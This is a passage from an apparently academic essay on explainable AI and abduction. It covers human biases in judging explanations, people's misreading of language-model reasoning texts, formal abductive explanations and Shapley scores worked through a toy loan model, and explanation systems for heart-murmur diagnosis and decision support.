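But the researchers had told the writers where the car was going, and one of the requests mentioned its goal. The answers to the plain request for a description are better evidence of what people do unprompted. About 38% of these contained words that suggested a purpose, such as "wait to" or "in order to". Even this figure may slightly overstate how often people explain spontaneously, since they could answer the four requests in any order and the count included phrases such as "have to". The cars also behaved sensibly. A purpose would be much less help in explaining the toaster, since nothing suggests that the classifier was trying to achieve anything by outputting "quill".

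### Theories about missing posts

People sometimes explain an AI system's behaviour without knowing that the system exists. Researchers call people's informal ideas about how a technology works *folk theories*. In 1982 Clayton Lewis and Robert Mack described the often mistaken theories that people develop about computers. In a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, more than half of 40 Facebook users did not know that an algorithm chose which posts appeared in their feed. Participants often thought that posts were missing because their friends had decided to exclude them.

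This matches the claim by Hoffman, Miller and Clancey more closely than most of the laboratory evidence does. The participants noticed that something was missing and, without an explanation tool, arrived at a cause that would account for it. It is also a painful example of the "best of a bad lot" problem, because people who had never heard of the algorithm could not consider it as a possible cause. But the evidence comes from what people told researchers, so it can't show whether they compared hypotheses or simply took offence.

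### Where explanations mislead people

Psychologists have found several biases in how people judge explanations, and some of these also affect which hypotheses people think of. Lombrozo (2016) reports that children and adults use explanatory virtues such as simplicity and breadth both when they come up with explanations and when they judge them. In an earlier experiment, Lombrozo described a patient with two symptoms. One disease would cause both symptoms, and two other diseases would cause one each. People tended to find the single disease the more satisfying explanation, and they needed considerable evidence that the pair was more probable before they changed their minds. This preference can lead people to choose the less probable explanation. If 1 person in 1,000 has the single disease, and 1 in 10 has each of the others independently, the pair is ten times as common as the single disease.

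Outside such puzzles, people can prefer explanations with more causes. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes a study by Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues in which participants gave higher ratings to explanations with several causes. One question was why China's population kept rising despite the one-child policy. Participants also seemed to accept the causes they were given as true, including some that were false. Gyevnar and colleagues also found that people gave higher ratings to explanations of the car's behaviour that mentioned more causes. Users may therefore want an explanation that seems to cover everything, even if it is longer, and a system could satisfy them by adding causes that played no part.

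When people know of several possible causes, they tend to discount one after learning about another. If they learn that it rained overnight, they are less inclined to think the sprinkler wet the lawn, although both may have done so. This can be reasonable, because rain alone would account for the wet grass. But the first loan refusal had two sufficient causes. If the bank mentions only the low income, the applicant may wrongly stop worrying about the debt and the job.

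Coincidence in time can also strongly suggest a cause. Robert Thorstad and Phillip Wolff had people ride in a lift with a man who moved his hands apart as the doors were closing. The doors reopened three times in a row because an accomplice outside pressed the button. Most of the riders' explanations credited the man in the lift. When asked what they had ultimately concluded, the riders were less convinced than they had been at the time. Similarly, a user who rewords a request and gets a better answer may credit the new wording, although a language model can give different answers to the same wording.

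People also tend to think they understand mechanisms better than they do, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings started fairly high, fell when people tried to write out how each device worked, and fell further when they had to answer a question such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Michael Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion in people using a system that predicted whether borrowers would default.

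The illusion makes ratings a poor measure of whether an explanation works. Greta Warren and colleagues gave people a system that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. Some participants saw counterfactual explanations, such as "John would have been under the limit if he had drunk less", and others saw causal ones, such as "John was over the limit because he drank a lot". People were more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations, but both kinds improved their predictions of the system's decisions equally.

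People can feel they understand explanations that contain no useful information, and Miller cites an experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues as support. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to show that users reason abductively, because a person who generates hypotheses and tests them against the evidence should notice that an empty explanation gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis over another.

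Other users ignore explanations. Miller reports several experiments in which most participants did not engage with explanation tools. He adds that when his own group gave expert board-game players an AI assistant, many hardly considered its recommendations, and adding explanations did not help because the players mostly ignored those too. Tests of decision aids have produced similar results. The players may have been reasoning abductively about the game and had no interest in the assistant, which would fit Miller's distinction between the two lines of reasoning. If so, the claim that users begin to explain a system as soon as they start using it is too strong.

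### Reading a language model's reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning, which might seem to make the user's task easier. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in such a text affect a later one. They took 30 chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple arithmetic problems. For a given sentence, the researchers deleted earlier sentences one at a time, let the model continue, and checked whether the meaning of that sentence changed. If it did, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause.

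Eighty people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 questions each. Each question showed four sentences, along with a later sentence and what it would change to if one of the four were removed. Participants had to pick which one, and could earn a bonus for doing well. Their accuracy was 29%, when guessing would have given 25%. Education and experience with AI made no difference. Even on the questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

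One question concerned a runner who does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. A remark about breaking the problem down step by step influenced the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier sentence that repeats the figures from the problem had no effect, although it seems the more obvious explanation.

This is good evidence that people who read a chain of thought as a person's reasoning will misunderstand how one sentence affects the next, but weaker evidence about why the model reached its answer. The figure of 60 metres was also in the original problem, so the model could still use it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. Deleting one source of information at a time can miss a cause that has a backup, just as changing one entry on the form could not reverse the first loan refusal. A different next sentence may also still lead to the same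 answer.

Participants had a fair chance to reason abductively, since they knew what had changed and had to find the cause. They probably read the text as they would read human writing, where a sentence about 60 metres depends on an earlier mention of 60 metres. Levy and colleagues recommend investigating the text instead of taking it at face value.

People's feeling of understanding is easy to increase. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote explanations to accompany the visual output of XAI tools. With these explanations, users' average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and their trust in the AI system also rose. The analysis suggests that people trusted the system more partly because they felt they understood it better. Given what Rozenblit and Keil found about zips, the higher ratings don't show that users knew more about how the system worked,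 and the added trust may have been undeserved.

### Telling abduction apart from the alternatives

A user who says that the classifier was looking at the towel may have reached that explanation in several ways. They may have considered the towel as a possible cause and checked whether it would account for the label. They may have assumed that the classifier noticed what they would have noticed themselves. They may also have remembered a similar mistake, or trusted a tool that pointed to the towel. The user would say the same thing in each case, so to tell these apart, researchers need to see what happens when the circumstances change.

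| If the user relies mainly on | The user's explanation should |
|---|---|
| Abduction | change when another cause would explain the evidence better |
| Projection | follow what would have misled the user |
| Association | follow the most familiar cause of similar mistakes |
| Trust | follow whatever the tool offers, even if it is empty |

Projection and association can also supply the hypotheses for an abduction. Schank and Leake (1989) argued that people often explain a new event by remembering an old explanation and adapting it to fit. Someone who recalls that a classifier once confused a dog with a wolf because of snow in the background might adapt that explanation to the towel, which requires some thought about whether it would explain the new case. Abduction differs from projection and association in that the person cares whether the hypothesis accounts for the facts, and drops it if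 another accounts for them better.

The existing experiments rarely test this. According to the Psychonomic Society's *It's Tricky to Build an Explanation Machine*, psychologists have mostly asked people to choose between ready-made explanations, whereas in daily life people usually have to think of their own. Yang and colleagues changed the evidence but supplied the possible answers. Their alternative versions of the theory either ignored the saliency map or compared it with the map people would have drawn, so comparing these versions can't show whether people interpreted it in a way that didn't involve projection. Gyevnar and colleagues let people write their own explanations but gave them no new evidence that might have changed their minds. Vasileiou and colleagues surprised people and then gave them an explanation, but did not let them investigate which explanation was true.

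A better experiment could use a classifier that secretly depends on something people would not look at, such as the colour of the table. Participants would sort photographs with its help, and the researchers would watch what they did after it gave a strange label, before asking questions or offering tools. It would have to be easy for participants to carry on sorting, or the experiment would again force them to explain. Those who wanted to investigate could crop or recolour the photographs and run the classifier again.

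Someone who only projects would probably keep altering the toaster and the towel. Someone reasoning abductively might start there too, but should move on to the table when those changes make no difference. They should then be able to predict the label of a new toaster on a table of another colour. To test trust, the researchers could later give some participants a confidently worded explanation that attributed the label to the towel. Participants who had already seen the label stay the same without the towel would have good reason to reject it.

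## "Abductive explanations" in formal explainable AI

Psychologists find it hard to tell whether a person is reasoning abductively. Logicians avoid this difficulty by defining abduction as a relation between statements, which a computer can check. Their version, logic-based abduction, requires a theory, an observation and a list of permitted hypotheses. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) defines an explanation as a set of these hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation, meaning that the observation must be true if the theory and the hypotheses are.

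Suppose the theory is that rain wets both the lawn and the road, while the sprinkler wets only the lawn. The lawn is wet, and the permitted hypotheses are that it rained and that the sprinkler was on. Either would explain the wet lawn. If the theory also includes the fact that the road is dry, rain contradicts it and only the sprinkler remains. Contradictory statements entail everything, so without the consistency condition, a hypothesis that contradicted the theory would explain any observation.

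If nobody has looked at the road, rain and the sprinkler together also entail that the lawn is wet. Researchers therefore usually want a minimal explanation, one that no longer entails the observation if any part is removed.

These conditions still allow some poor explanations. If "the lawn is wet" were on the list of hypotheses, it would count as an explanation of itself. *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation* (2026) therefore treats entailment as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation, and also requires that neither the theory nor the hypothesis entail the observation on its own.

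### Carrying the definition over to classifiers

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied this definition to classifiers. The theory is a logical description of the model, the observation is the model's output for a particular input, and the permitted hypotheses are the values in that input. A minimal explanation, called a *formal abductive explanation* or AXp, is a set of these values that guarantees the output whatever the other values are, and every value in the set is needed for the guarantee.

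Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives the exact definition. Let κ be the model, v the input in question and c the output, so that κ(v) = c. A set X of inputs is a *weak AXp* if:

for every possible input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) = c

An AXp is a weak AXp that contains no smaller weak AXp.

In the toy lending model, an applicant needs a high income and either low debt or a permanent job. The first refused applicant had none of these, so the refusal has two AXps, {income} and {debt, job}. The set {income, debt} also guarantees a refusal, but it is only a weak AXp because income alone is enough. {debt, job} is an AXp even though {income} is shorter, because neither debt nor job is enough alone.

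Every value in an AXp must be needed, so an irrelevant fact such as eye colour could never appear in one for this model. This solves one of the problems with Hempel's account of explanation, which allows irrelevant facts.

The guarantee also rules out a more common fault. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) warn that popular tools can give an explanation for a declined loan that is equally consistent with an approved one. "The job is temporary" would be such an explanation here, since the bank lends to some temporary workers.

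Abductive explanations may help even with models that people can read. Marques-Silva discusses a decision tree, a flow chart of simple questions, that classifies positions in noughts and crosses. For one position, the tree checks five squares before reaching an answer, but the contents of two of them are enough to guarantee that answer. Someone who followed Rudin's advice and used a readable model could still wrongly think the other three squares were reasons for the answer.

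### Dropping one input at a time

The algorithm used by Ignatiev and colleagues starts with every input fixed at its actual value. It then frees one input and uses a solver, a program for reasoning about logical or numerical constraints, to look for a case with the same values for the fixed inputs but a different output. If no such case exists, the input stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again. Once it has tried every input, those still fixed form an AXp. One pass is enough because freeing more inputs can't rule out a case the solver has already found, so an input that was needed earlier is still needed at the end.

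For the refused applicant, suppose the algorithm tries freeing income first. Nobody with high debt and a temporary job gets a loan, so income stays free. When the algorithm then frees debt, the solver finds an applicant with a high income, low debt and a temporary job who gets a loan, so debt stays fixed. Job stays fixed for a similar reason, and the result is {debt, job}. If the algorithm starts with debt or job instead, it ends with {income}. A bank that reported only one AXp could therefore choose which reason to give the applicant by choosing the order.

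The algorithm calls the solver once for each input, but a single call can take a long time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that this check is NP-complete for neural networks, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Finding the AXp with the fewest inputs is even harder and may take exponentially many calls.

The difficulty of finding one abductive explanation (AXp) depends on the model. According to Marques-Silva, fast algorithms exist for decision trees. For random forests, in which many trees vote, the problem is hard in theory, but solvers usually find an AXp quickly. For large neural networks, the problem was also hard in practice.

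### From short forms to photographs

In their first experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues used 12 public datasets with 9 to 32 inputs, and networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. With the better of two types of solver, a laptop took less than a second on average to find an AXp. Depending on the dataset, the average AXp contained 28.5% to 86.7% of the inputs. The search for the shortest AXps ran out of time on three datasets, and where it succeeded, the AXps it found were usually only a little shorter.

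One dataset contained the votes of members of the US Congress on 16 issues. The researchers trained four networks to predict a member's party, and used AXps to explain why each had classified the same person as a Republican. The AXps contained only three to five votes, so a person could easily read them. But they were not all the same, because the networks had learned different rules.

Pictures of handwritten digits were much harder to explain. Even for a network that only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3, finding an AXp took about 53 seconds. The average AXp contained about 500 of the 784 pixels, or 64%. The researchers found no shortest AXp within an hour. When the algorithm went through the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, it discarded the top of the picture and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues admit that the resulting explanation is logically correct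 but gives users no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave different AXps.

Solvers can now compute AXps for small networks quickly. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, tested a network that estimates the risk of a heart attack from 13 medical measurements. The standard method found an AXp in 0.08 seconds on average, using 13 solver calls.

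For larger networks, researchers make the check easier by accepting a weaker guarantee or an explanation that may be larger than necessary. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons that behave alike, and proves that any explanation that guarantees the smaller network's output also guarantees the original's. This guarantee covers only a limited range of values for the inputs outside the explanation, whereas a true AXp covers every possible value. *FAME* (2026) reports the first approximate AXps for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on a standard set of small photographs, where exact methods are too slow. These approximate AXps may include pixels that a true AXp would leave out, so *FAME* also measures how large the difference could be. This ResNet is still far smaller than a language model.

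Long AXps are of little use to people, so Izza and colleagues study sets of inputs that make the output probable without guaranteeing it. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, 75% of those with high debt are refused, so with a threshold of 70% the debt alone would explain the first refusal. This explanation is shorter than {debt, job}, but it doesn't guarantee a refusal, since an applicant with high debt, a high income and a permanent job would get a loan.

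### The changes that would reverse the refusal

A *contrastive explanation*, in Marques-Silva's sense, is a minimal set of inputs that could change the output if they were free to vary while the others stayed the same. The first refusal has two, {income, debt} and {income, job}. A counterfactual explanation also gives new values for the inputs that would change the output.

Each list can be worked out from the other. The output cannot change while all the values in an AXp stay the same, so any change that reverses the refusal must include at least one input from every AXp. Here it must include income, the only member of {income}, and either debt or job from {debt, job}, which gives the two contrastive explanations. Conversely, an AXp must contain at least one input from each contrastive explanation, since otherwise the refusal could be reversed without changing any value in the AXp. Income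 appears in both contrastive explanations, so it is enough alone, while an AXp without income needs both debt and job. Researchers proved in 2020 that this duality holds for every classifier, building on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faults in machines.

The applicant can see from the full list of AXps that a pay rise would not be enough, because {debt, job} would still guarantee a refusal. The list also gives almost the whole rule. Low income always leads to refusal, and so does high debt combined with a temporary job. Since high debt alone does not guarantee refusal, some applicants with high debt must get a loan, and they can only be those with a high income and a permanent job. By the same argument, temporary workers with a high income and low debt also get one. The list leaves open only the decision for applicants with a high income, low debt and a permanent job.

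With continuous inputs, the applicant would learn much less. An AXp for someone who earns £30,000 might show that this exact income guarantees a refusal, without giving the income at which refusals stop. Labbaf and colleagues criticise AXps for this, and instead compute regions in which all inputs get the same output. Neither list shows the order in which the program made its checks.

### Shapley scores for the same refusal

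SHAP would give the applicant a score for each input. To calculate the scores exactly, count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and assume that the three inputs are independent and evenly split. The bank approves three of the eight kinds of applicant, so before anyone looks at the form the chance of approval is 3/8. This is the baseline. The chance changes as someone reads the entries:

| Entries known | Chance of approval |
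|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| High debt | 1/4 |
| Temporary job | 1/4 |
| High debt and temporary job | 0 |
| Low income, with or without the others | 0 |

The Shapley score of an entry is the average change it makes over all six orders in which someone could read the form. Income lowers the chance by 3/8 in the two orders where it comes first, by 1/4 in the two where it comes second, and not at all in the two where it comes last, so its score is −5/24. The debt lowers the chance by 1/8 in the two orders where it comes first and by 1/4 in the one where it comes second, after the job. It makes no difference in the other three, so its score is −2/24. The job also scores −2/24. The three scores add up to −9/24, or −3/8, which takes the chance from the baseline down to 0.

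The applicant learns that income counted most and roughly by how much. The scores do not show that a low income was enough for a refusal, or that the debt and the job together were enough. The scores also depend on which applicants are common. If almost everybody had a low income, learning that this applicant did too would hardly change the chance of approval. AXps do not depend on this, but they must hold for every combination of inputs, including ones that never occur in practice.

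### Do Shapley scores mislead?

Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argued in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) that using Shapley values to explain models is "fundamentally flawed". They call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one AXp. In their view, a score misleads people if it is zero for a relevant input or nonzero for an irrelevant one.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. Suppose both inputs are 1. The first input alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant, yet the first scores 0 and the second scores 1/4. The first scores 0 because two changes cancel out. Learning its value raises the expected output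 from 3/4 to 1 if the second is unknown, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if the second is known.

Such cases also occur in models not designed as counterexamples. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, looked for decisions in which an irrelevant input had a larger score, ignoring the sign, than a relevant one. They found this in 19.7% of the possible cases for a published medical decision tree and 16.8% for a textbook tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. For five classifiers they built from public datasets, the figure ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. All these models had nine inputs or fewer, because exact Shapley values are usually too slow to compute for complex models.

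An obvious defence of Shapley scores is that they measure something different from AXps. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they cannot see what the scores could mean that would not mislead people. One possible meaning can be seen in the case of the second refused applicant, who had a high income, high debt and a temporary job. The only AXp is {debt, job}, so income is irrelevant, but its Shapley score is +5/24, while debt and job score −7/24 each. The positive score correctly reflects that a high income generally improves an applicant's chances. It would mislead only someone who took it to mean that income made a difference to this decision.

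Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, whose work SHAP builds on, encouraged that mistake in 2010 by writing that an input with no influence on the prediction gets a score of 0. This is true of an input that the model never uses, but an input that merely makes no difference in the case at hand can get a nonzero score. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which deals mainly with database queries, agrees with the critics that SHAP fails a natural condition of this kind. The critics are right that a score of zero doesn't prove that an input played no part, but they go too far in arguing that the scores are useless, because they assume that belonging to an AXp is the only kind of importance.

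The critics have since proposed a fix that keeps the Shapley formula. Létoffé and colleagues replace the chance of approval with a value that is 1 if the known entries guarantee the output and 0 if they do not. The first applicant's scores then become 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for debt and job. The second applicant's become 0 for income and 1/2 each for debt and job.

For complex models, they check the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so an input may look sufficient just because the sample contains no exception. On 11 datasets, they compared the inputs that the new scores ranked as most important with those that SHAP ranked as most important, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0 for handwritten digits and 0.84 for a simple dataset about irises. They concluded that there is essentially no correlation between the two methods, which fits the result for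 digits much better than the result for irises.

### Is an AXp really abductive?

Some researchers object to the name "abductive explanation". Labbaf and colleagues say that it misuses the term "abduction", because abduction in general is not restricted to the values of one sample. Létoffé and colleagues reply by restating the explanations as an abduction problem. For each input, the hypothesis is that it has its actual value, and the observation is that the model gives its actual output. A set of these hypotheses, together with the model, entails the observation exactly when the set is a weak AXp. This is a good answer under logicians' definition of abduction, which allows any list of hypotheses.

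But the translation also makes the consistency condition redundant, because the hypotheses are all true of the actual case and so can never contradict the theory the way rain contradicted the dry road.

For Peirce and Harman, the reasoner does not yet know whether a hypothesis is true, and has reason to suspect or believe it because it would explain something. Whoever computes an AXp for the first refusal already knows from the form that the applicant has a low income, so the refusal adds no evidence for it. In the terms of Peirce's bean example, this person has the rule, the case and the result, and only wants to know how much of the case was needed for the result. The solver answers by deduction, so its answer, unlike an abductive conclusion, cannot be overturned by a later discovery as long as the description of the model is correct.

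Abduction as Miller describes it also involves generating hypotheses, judging how plausible they are and selecting the best. The algorithm takes its candidates from the values on the form and does not judge their plausibility, since a set of values either guarantees the output or does not. If there are several AXps, "best" can only mean shortest, unless a user sets other preferences. The Josephsons' schema requires that no other hypothesis explain the data as well as the chosen one does, but {income} and {debt, job} are both correct, and accepting one gives no reason to doubt the other.

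The name "abductive" can still be defended. The search works backwards from an output to conditions that would account for it, and an AXp strictly satisfies the second line of Peirce's 1903 schema, because if the income is low, the refusal is a matter of course. AXps for the refusal also meet the extra conditions in *AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation*, because neither the bank's rule alone nor the low income alone entails the refusal.

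The same computation can also serve for abduction in the philosophers' sense if the person using it doesn't know the recorded inputs. Suppose a customer with a high income, low debt and a permanent job knows the bank's rule, and the bank refuses them anyway. Something on file must be wrong. Logic-based abduction gives two minimal explanations: the bank has recorded a low income, or it has recorded both high debt and a temporary job. These are the same two sets as before, but now they are guesses, and the customer has to ask for the file to find out which is true.

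## Whether explanation tools give abductive explanations

When a bank refuses a customer who meets all its conditions, a logic program can list two errors in the file that would explain the refusal, but the customer still has to find out which one occurred. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen (2022), in *On Explainable AI and Abductive Inference*, think that XAI in general leaves people with this kind of work. They argue that current methods are far from giving human-like answers to "why" questions, and that a machine could do the missing work if it reasoned abductively.

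### Material for an explanation

Their argument concerns the *explainee*, the person who wants or receives an explanation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The results of current XAI methods come down to sets of causal attributions, which are claims about what contributed to an output.
2. The explainee has to decide which attributions to accept, by judging how good they are as explanations.
3. Judging which attributions explain best is abduction.
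4. Machine learning and the XAI techniques that go with it are inductive.
5. So current tools supply only the material for an explanation, and a machine would have to reason abductively to do the rest.

The most popular tools, such as SHAP and counterfactual explanations, produce causal attributions, but some tools produce more. A formal abductive explanation (AXp) gives the inputs that were enough to guarantee the output, and an account of the mechanism describes the steps between input and output.

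The explainee usually does have a choice. Two counterfactuals are true of the first loan refusal, and different attribution methods can give different scores for the same decision. However, the tools already make part of this choice. A counterfactual algorithm usually looks for the smallest change, and the algorithm for AXps returns {income} or {debt, job} depending on which input it tries first. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen could reply that neither criterion has much to do with how well the result explains the refusal. They would clearly be right about the order of the inputs, but less clearly about the smallest change, since a preference for small changes resembles parsimony, which many philosophers count as an explanatory virtue.

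The weakest step is the assumption that choosing between attributions is abduction. People reason abductively when they don't know which hypothesis is true. In the first loan refusal, the low income was enough for a refusal, and so was the high debt together with the temporary job. An applicant who picks one of these is choosing between two true explanations. They need the one that bears on their question. A program could often find it without abduction, by asking which colleague they are comparing themselves with and checking how the two forms differ.

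Abduction is necessary when the attributions leave rival hypotheses open. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a toaster "quill", and the heat map highlights the tea towel behind the toaster. The classifier may have responded to the feathers printed on the towel, the texture of the cloth, or the line where the towel meets the toaster. The heat map fits all three hypotheses, so someone has to think of them and find a test that distinguishes them. In this case Medianovskyi and Pietarinen are right that the tool provides only material for an explanation.

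Their description of machine learning as inductive fits training, in which a network learns patterns from examples. But it doesn't settle what the trained network can do, just as learning arithmetic from examples doesn't make addition inductive. *Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) describes many XAI techniques as deductive, because they apply rules that a model has already learned. A solver that finds an AXp certainly reaches it by deduction. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models can reason abductively.

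Explaining something doesn't always require abduction. A bank clerk who knows the lending rule can tell the second refused applicant that nobody with high debt and a temporary job gets a loan. This explanation is true, and the clerk deduced it from the rule. People use abduction to find explanations they can't look up or deduce. The argument is therefore much stronger for a large neural network, which has no readable rule, than for a short lending form.

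### Explaining as an activity

Hoffman and colleagues would not count even the clerk's sentence as an explanation in itself, because they use the word for an activity. This follows from their reading of Peirce, in which abduction is a process of building, exploring and revising a model of some system over time, rather than a single inference from given premises. They quote Roger Schank, who thought that being told an answer can be a waste of time, because people learn by constructing explanations and asking the questions that this raises.

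This is a good account of learning, but it goes too far as a claim about what explanations are. "Explanation" can mean the act of explaining or what somebody says when explaining. A textbook's sentence about why steel rails expand is an explanation in the second sense even when nobody is reading it. Hoffman and colleagues need this second sense too, because they quote with approval the Josephsons' schema, in which a hypothesis H would explain the data if it were true. H is a statement, and nobody could compare rival hypotheses as explanations if statements couldn't explain anything.

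The claim that only a conversation can be an explanation would also be awkward to apply in court. Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a description of its credit assessment, and judges had to decide whether that description explained the result. They could hardly have done so if the claim were true. A conversation can also go well, with plenty of questions and tests, and still end in a false conclusion.

These objections don't refute the weaker claim that what people do with a statement determines whether it helps them understand anything. That claim is enough to support Hoffman and colleagues' design advice. They complain that most XAI explanations concern single outputs and don't help users explore when a system works well, when it works badly and why. They want tools that let users discover this for themselves and share what they find. Someone who could run the classifier on a hundred pictures of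 toasters, with and without towels, would probably learn more than someone who studied one heat map.

Hoffman and colleagues also warn against confusing a program's abduction with a person's. Their example is a physics tutor built by Maxim Makatchev and colleagues, which turned students' essays into logical statements and searched for the proof that best matched them. The program inferred what the student was thinking, whether or not the student had reasoned abductively. Similarly, researchers have built machines that form and rank hypotheses, and machines of a different design that help people with their own hypotheses.

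### A machine that ranks diagnoses

Lim and colleagues built a system that evaluates the hypotheses itself. They object that heat maps show users where to look but leave them to work out what the highlighted areas mean. Their system diagnoses heart disease from sound recordings and explains its answer with a murmur diagram, which medical students learn to read.

A healthy heartbeat makes two sounds, "lub" and "dub", as valves close. A faulty valve adds a murmur, and the way its loudness changes suggests what is wrong:

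| Condition | Typical murmur |
|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis (stiff aortic valve) | Grows and then fades, between lub and dub |
| Mitral regurgitation (leaking mitral valve) | Stays level, between lub and dub |
| Mitral valve prolapse (mitral valve pops open) | A click, often followed by a level murmur, between lub and dub |
| Mitral stenosis (narrowed mitral valve) | A click, then fading, a low rumble and a rise, between dub and the next lub |

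Lim and colleagues turned each murmur into an equation made of straight lines. For aortic stenosis, suppose the murmur starts at time s with loudness h and peaks at time p. Its loudness at time t is then:

before the peak: h + a(t − s)

after the peak: h + a(p − s) − b(t − p)

Here a is how fast the murmur grows and b is how fast it fades.

A neural network first marks where the murmur is in one second of sound and makes a quick diagnosis. For each of the five possible diagnoses, including a healthy heart with no murmur, the program then adjusts the numbers that define that diagnosis's shape to fit the recording as closely as possible. The misfit is the average squared difference between the fitted shape and the recorded loudness. Another network uses the five misfits and the timing of the murmur to make a second diagnosis, and the program combines the two diagnoses into one.

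This is closer to abduction than the search for an AXp is. The diseases are rival hypotheses, nobody knows beforehand which one the patient has, and the sound is evidence for whichever would account for it best. But the developers wrote the list of diseases and the shapes by hand. Lim and colleagues say that this step calls for creative abduction, which they regard as an open research problem. A patient with some other heart disease would still get one of the five answers, which would be wrong even if it explained the sound better than the other four.

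Lim and colleagues used 1,000 recordings, with 200 for each diagnosis. They cut these into 14,672 overlapping clips and kept about half for testing.

| Version | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.0% |
| Network that also learns to locate the murmur | 91.7% |
| Full system, quick diagnosis only | 95.9% |
| Full system, shapes and timing only | 84.8% |
| Full system, both combined | 96.8% |

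The full system did almost 11 percentage points better than an ordinary network, but comparing the hypotheses contributed little of that gain directly. Diagnosis from the shapes and timing alone was slightly worse than the ordinary network's, and adding it to the quick diagnosis gained only 0.9 points. The quick diagnosis already had most of the improvement, which Lim and colleagues attribute to training the parts of the system together. Knowledge of murmurs evidently improved the network mostly through its training.

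The comparison of hypotheses also depends on the quick diagnosis. Prolapse and mitral stenosis have similar shapes, and Lim and colleagues say that the system tells them apart by whether the murmur comes before or after the dub. But the program records the murmur as coming after the dub only if the quick diagnosis was mitral stenosis. The timing therefore repeats the network's quick diagnosis and is not separate evidence.

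The system also doesn't always choose the shape that fits best. In Lim and colleagues' main example, the patient has a prolapse, but the misfit was smaller for aortic stenosis (2.5 millionths) than for prolapse or mitral stenosis (both 3.3 millionths). The system still correctly diagnosed prolapse, with near certainty, because its trained networks don't simply pick the smallest misfit. A doctor who thought the diagram showed the best-fitting shape would have misunderstood how the system reached its answer.

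Seven medical students then tried the system, on 40 cases in all. Each case came with one of three explanations: murmur diagrams, a heat map over a spectrogram (a picture of how the pitches in a sound change), or a heat map along a timeline. After seeing the explanation, the students trusted the AI in 12 of 14 cases with murmur diagrams, 5 of 13 with the spectrogram and 8 of 13 with the timeline. Six of the seven found the murmur diagrams the most convincing.

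One student said that the volume had seemed level until the red outline appeared, and then the rise and fall was clear. The outline may have helped the student hear the murmur correctly, or it may have just suggested that shape. We can't tell which from the study, because Lim and colleagues included only cases in which the AI was right. A diagram for a wrong diagnosis might have been just as convincing. They also acknowledge that they didn't compare the machine's hypotheses with the user's, so the students may have liked the diagrams mainly because they had learned to read them at medical school.

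### A machine that responds to the person's hypothesis

Miller agrees that abduction matters, but he thinks decision aids should support people's own abductive reasoning instead of giving them abductive explanations. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. When more than 100 people at a talk by Miller had to choose between the two, only three preferred Bluster. Miller thinks most explainable decision aids are like Bluster.

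Miller calls the alternative *evaluative AI*. The machine may narrow down the options, but the person decides which to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. In his sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the machine highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding count for it, while its itchiness and asymmetric shape count against it.

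Miller hopes that this will reduce both *over-reliance*, which is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, and *under-reliance*, which is rejecting the advice when it is right. He suspects that a recommendation makes people fixate on one hypothesis, and that an explanation of the recommendation can make this worse because it supports the same hypothesis.

He cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The most successful trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This fits Peirce's view that a guess is only the start of an inquiry. It also suggests that a longer list of hypotheses won't help much unless people test them.

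Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that considering several hypotheses takes more effort than accepting one answer. He recommends evaluative AI mainly for decisions that are fairly important and infrequent, where a person is accountable and has time to think.

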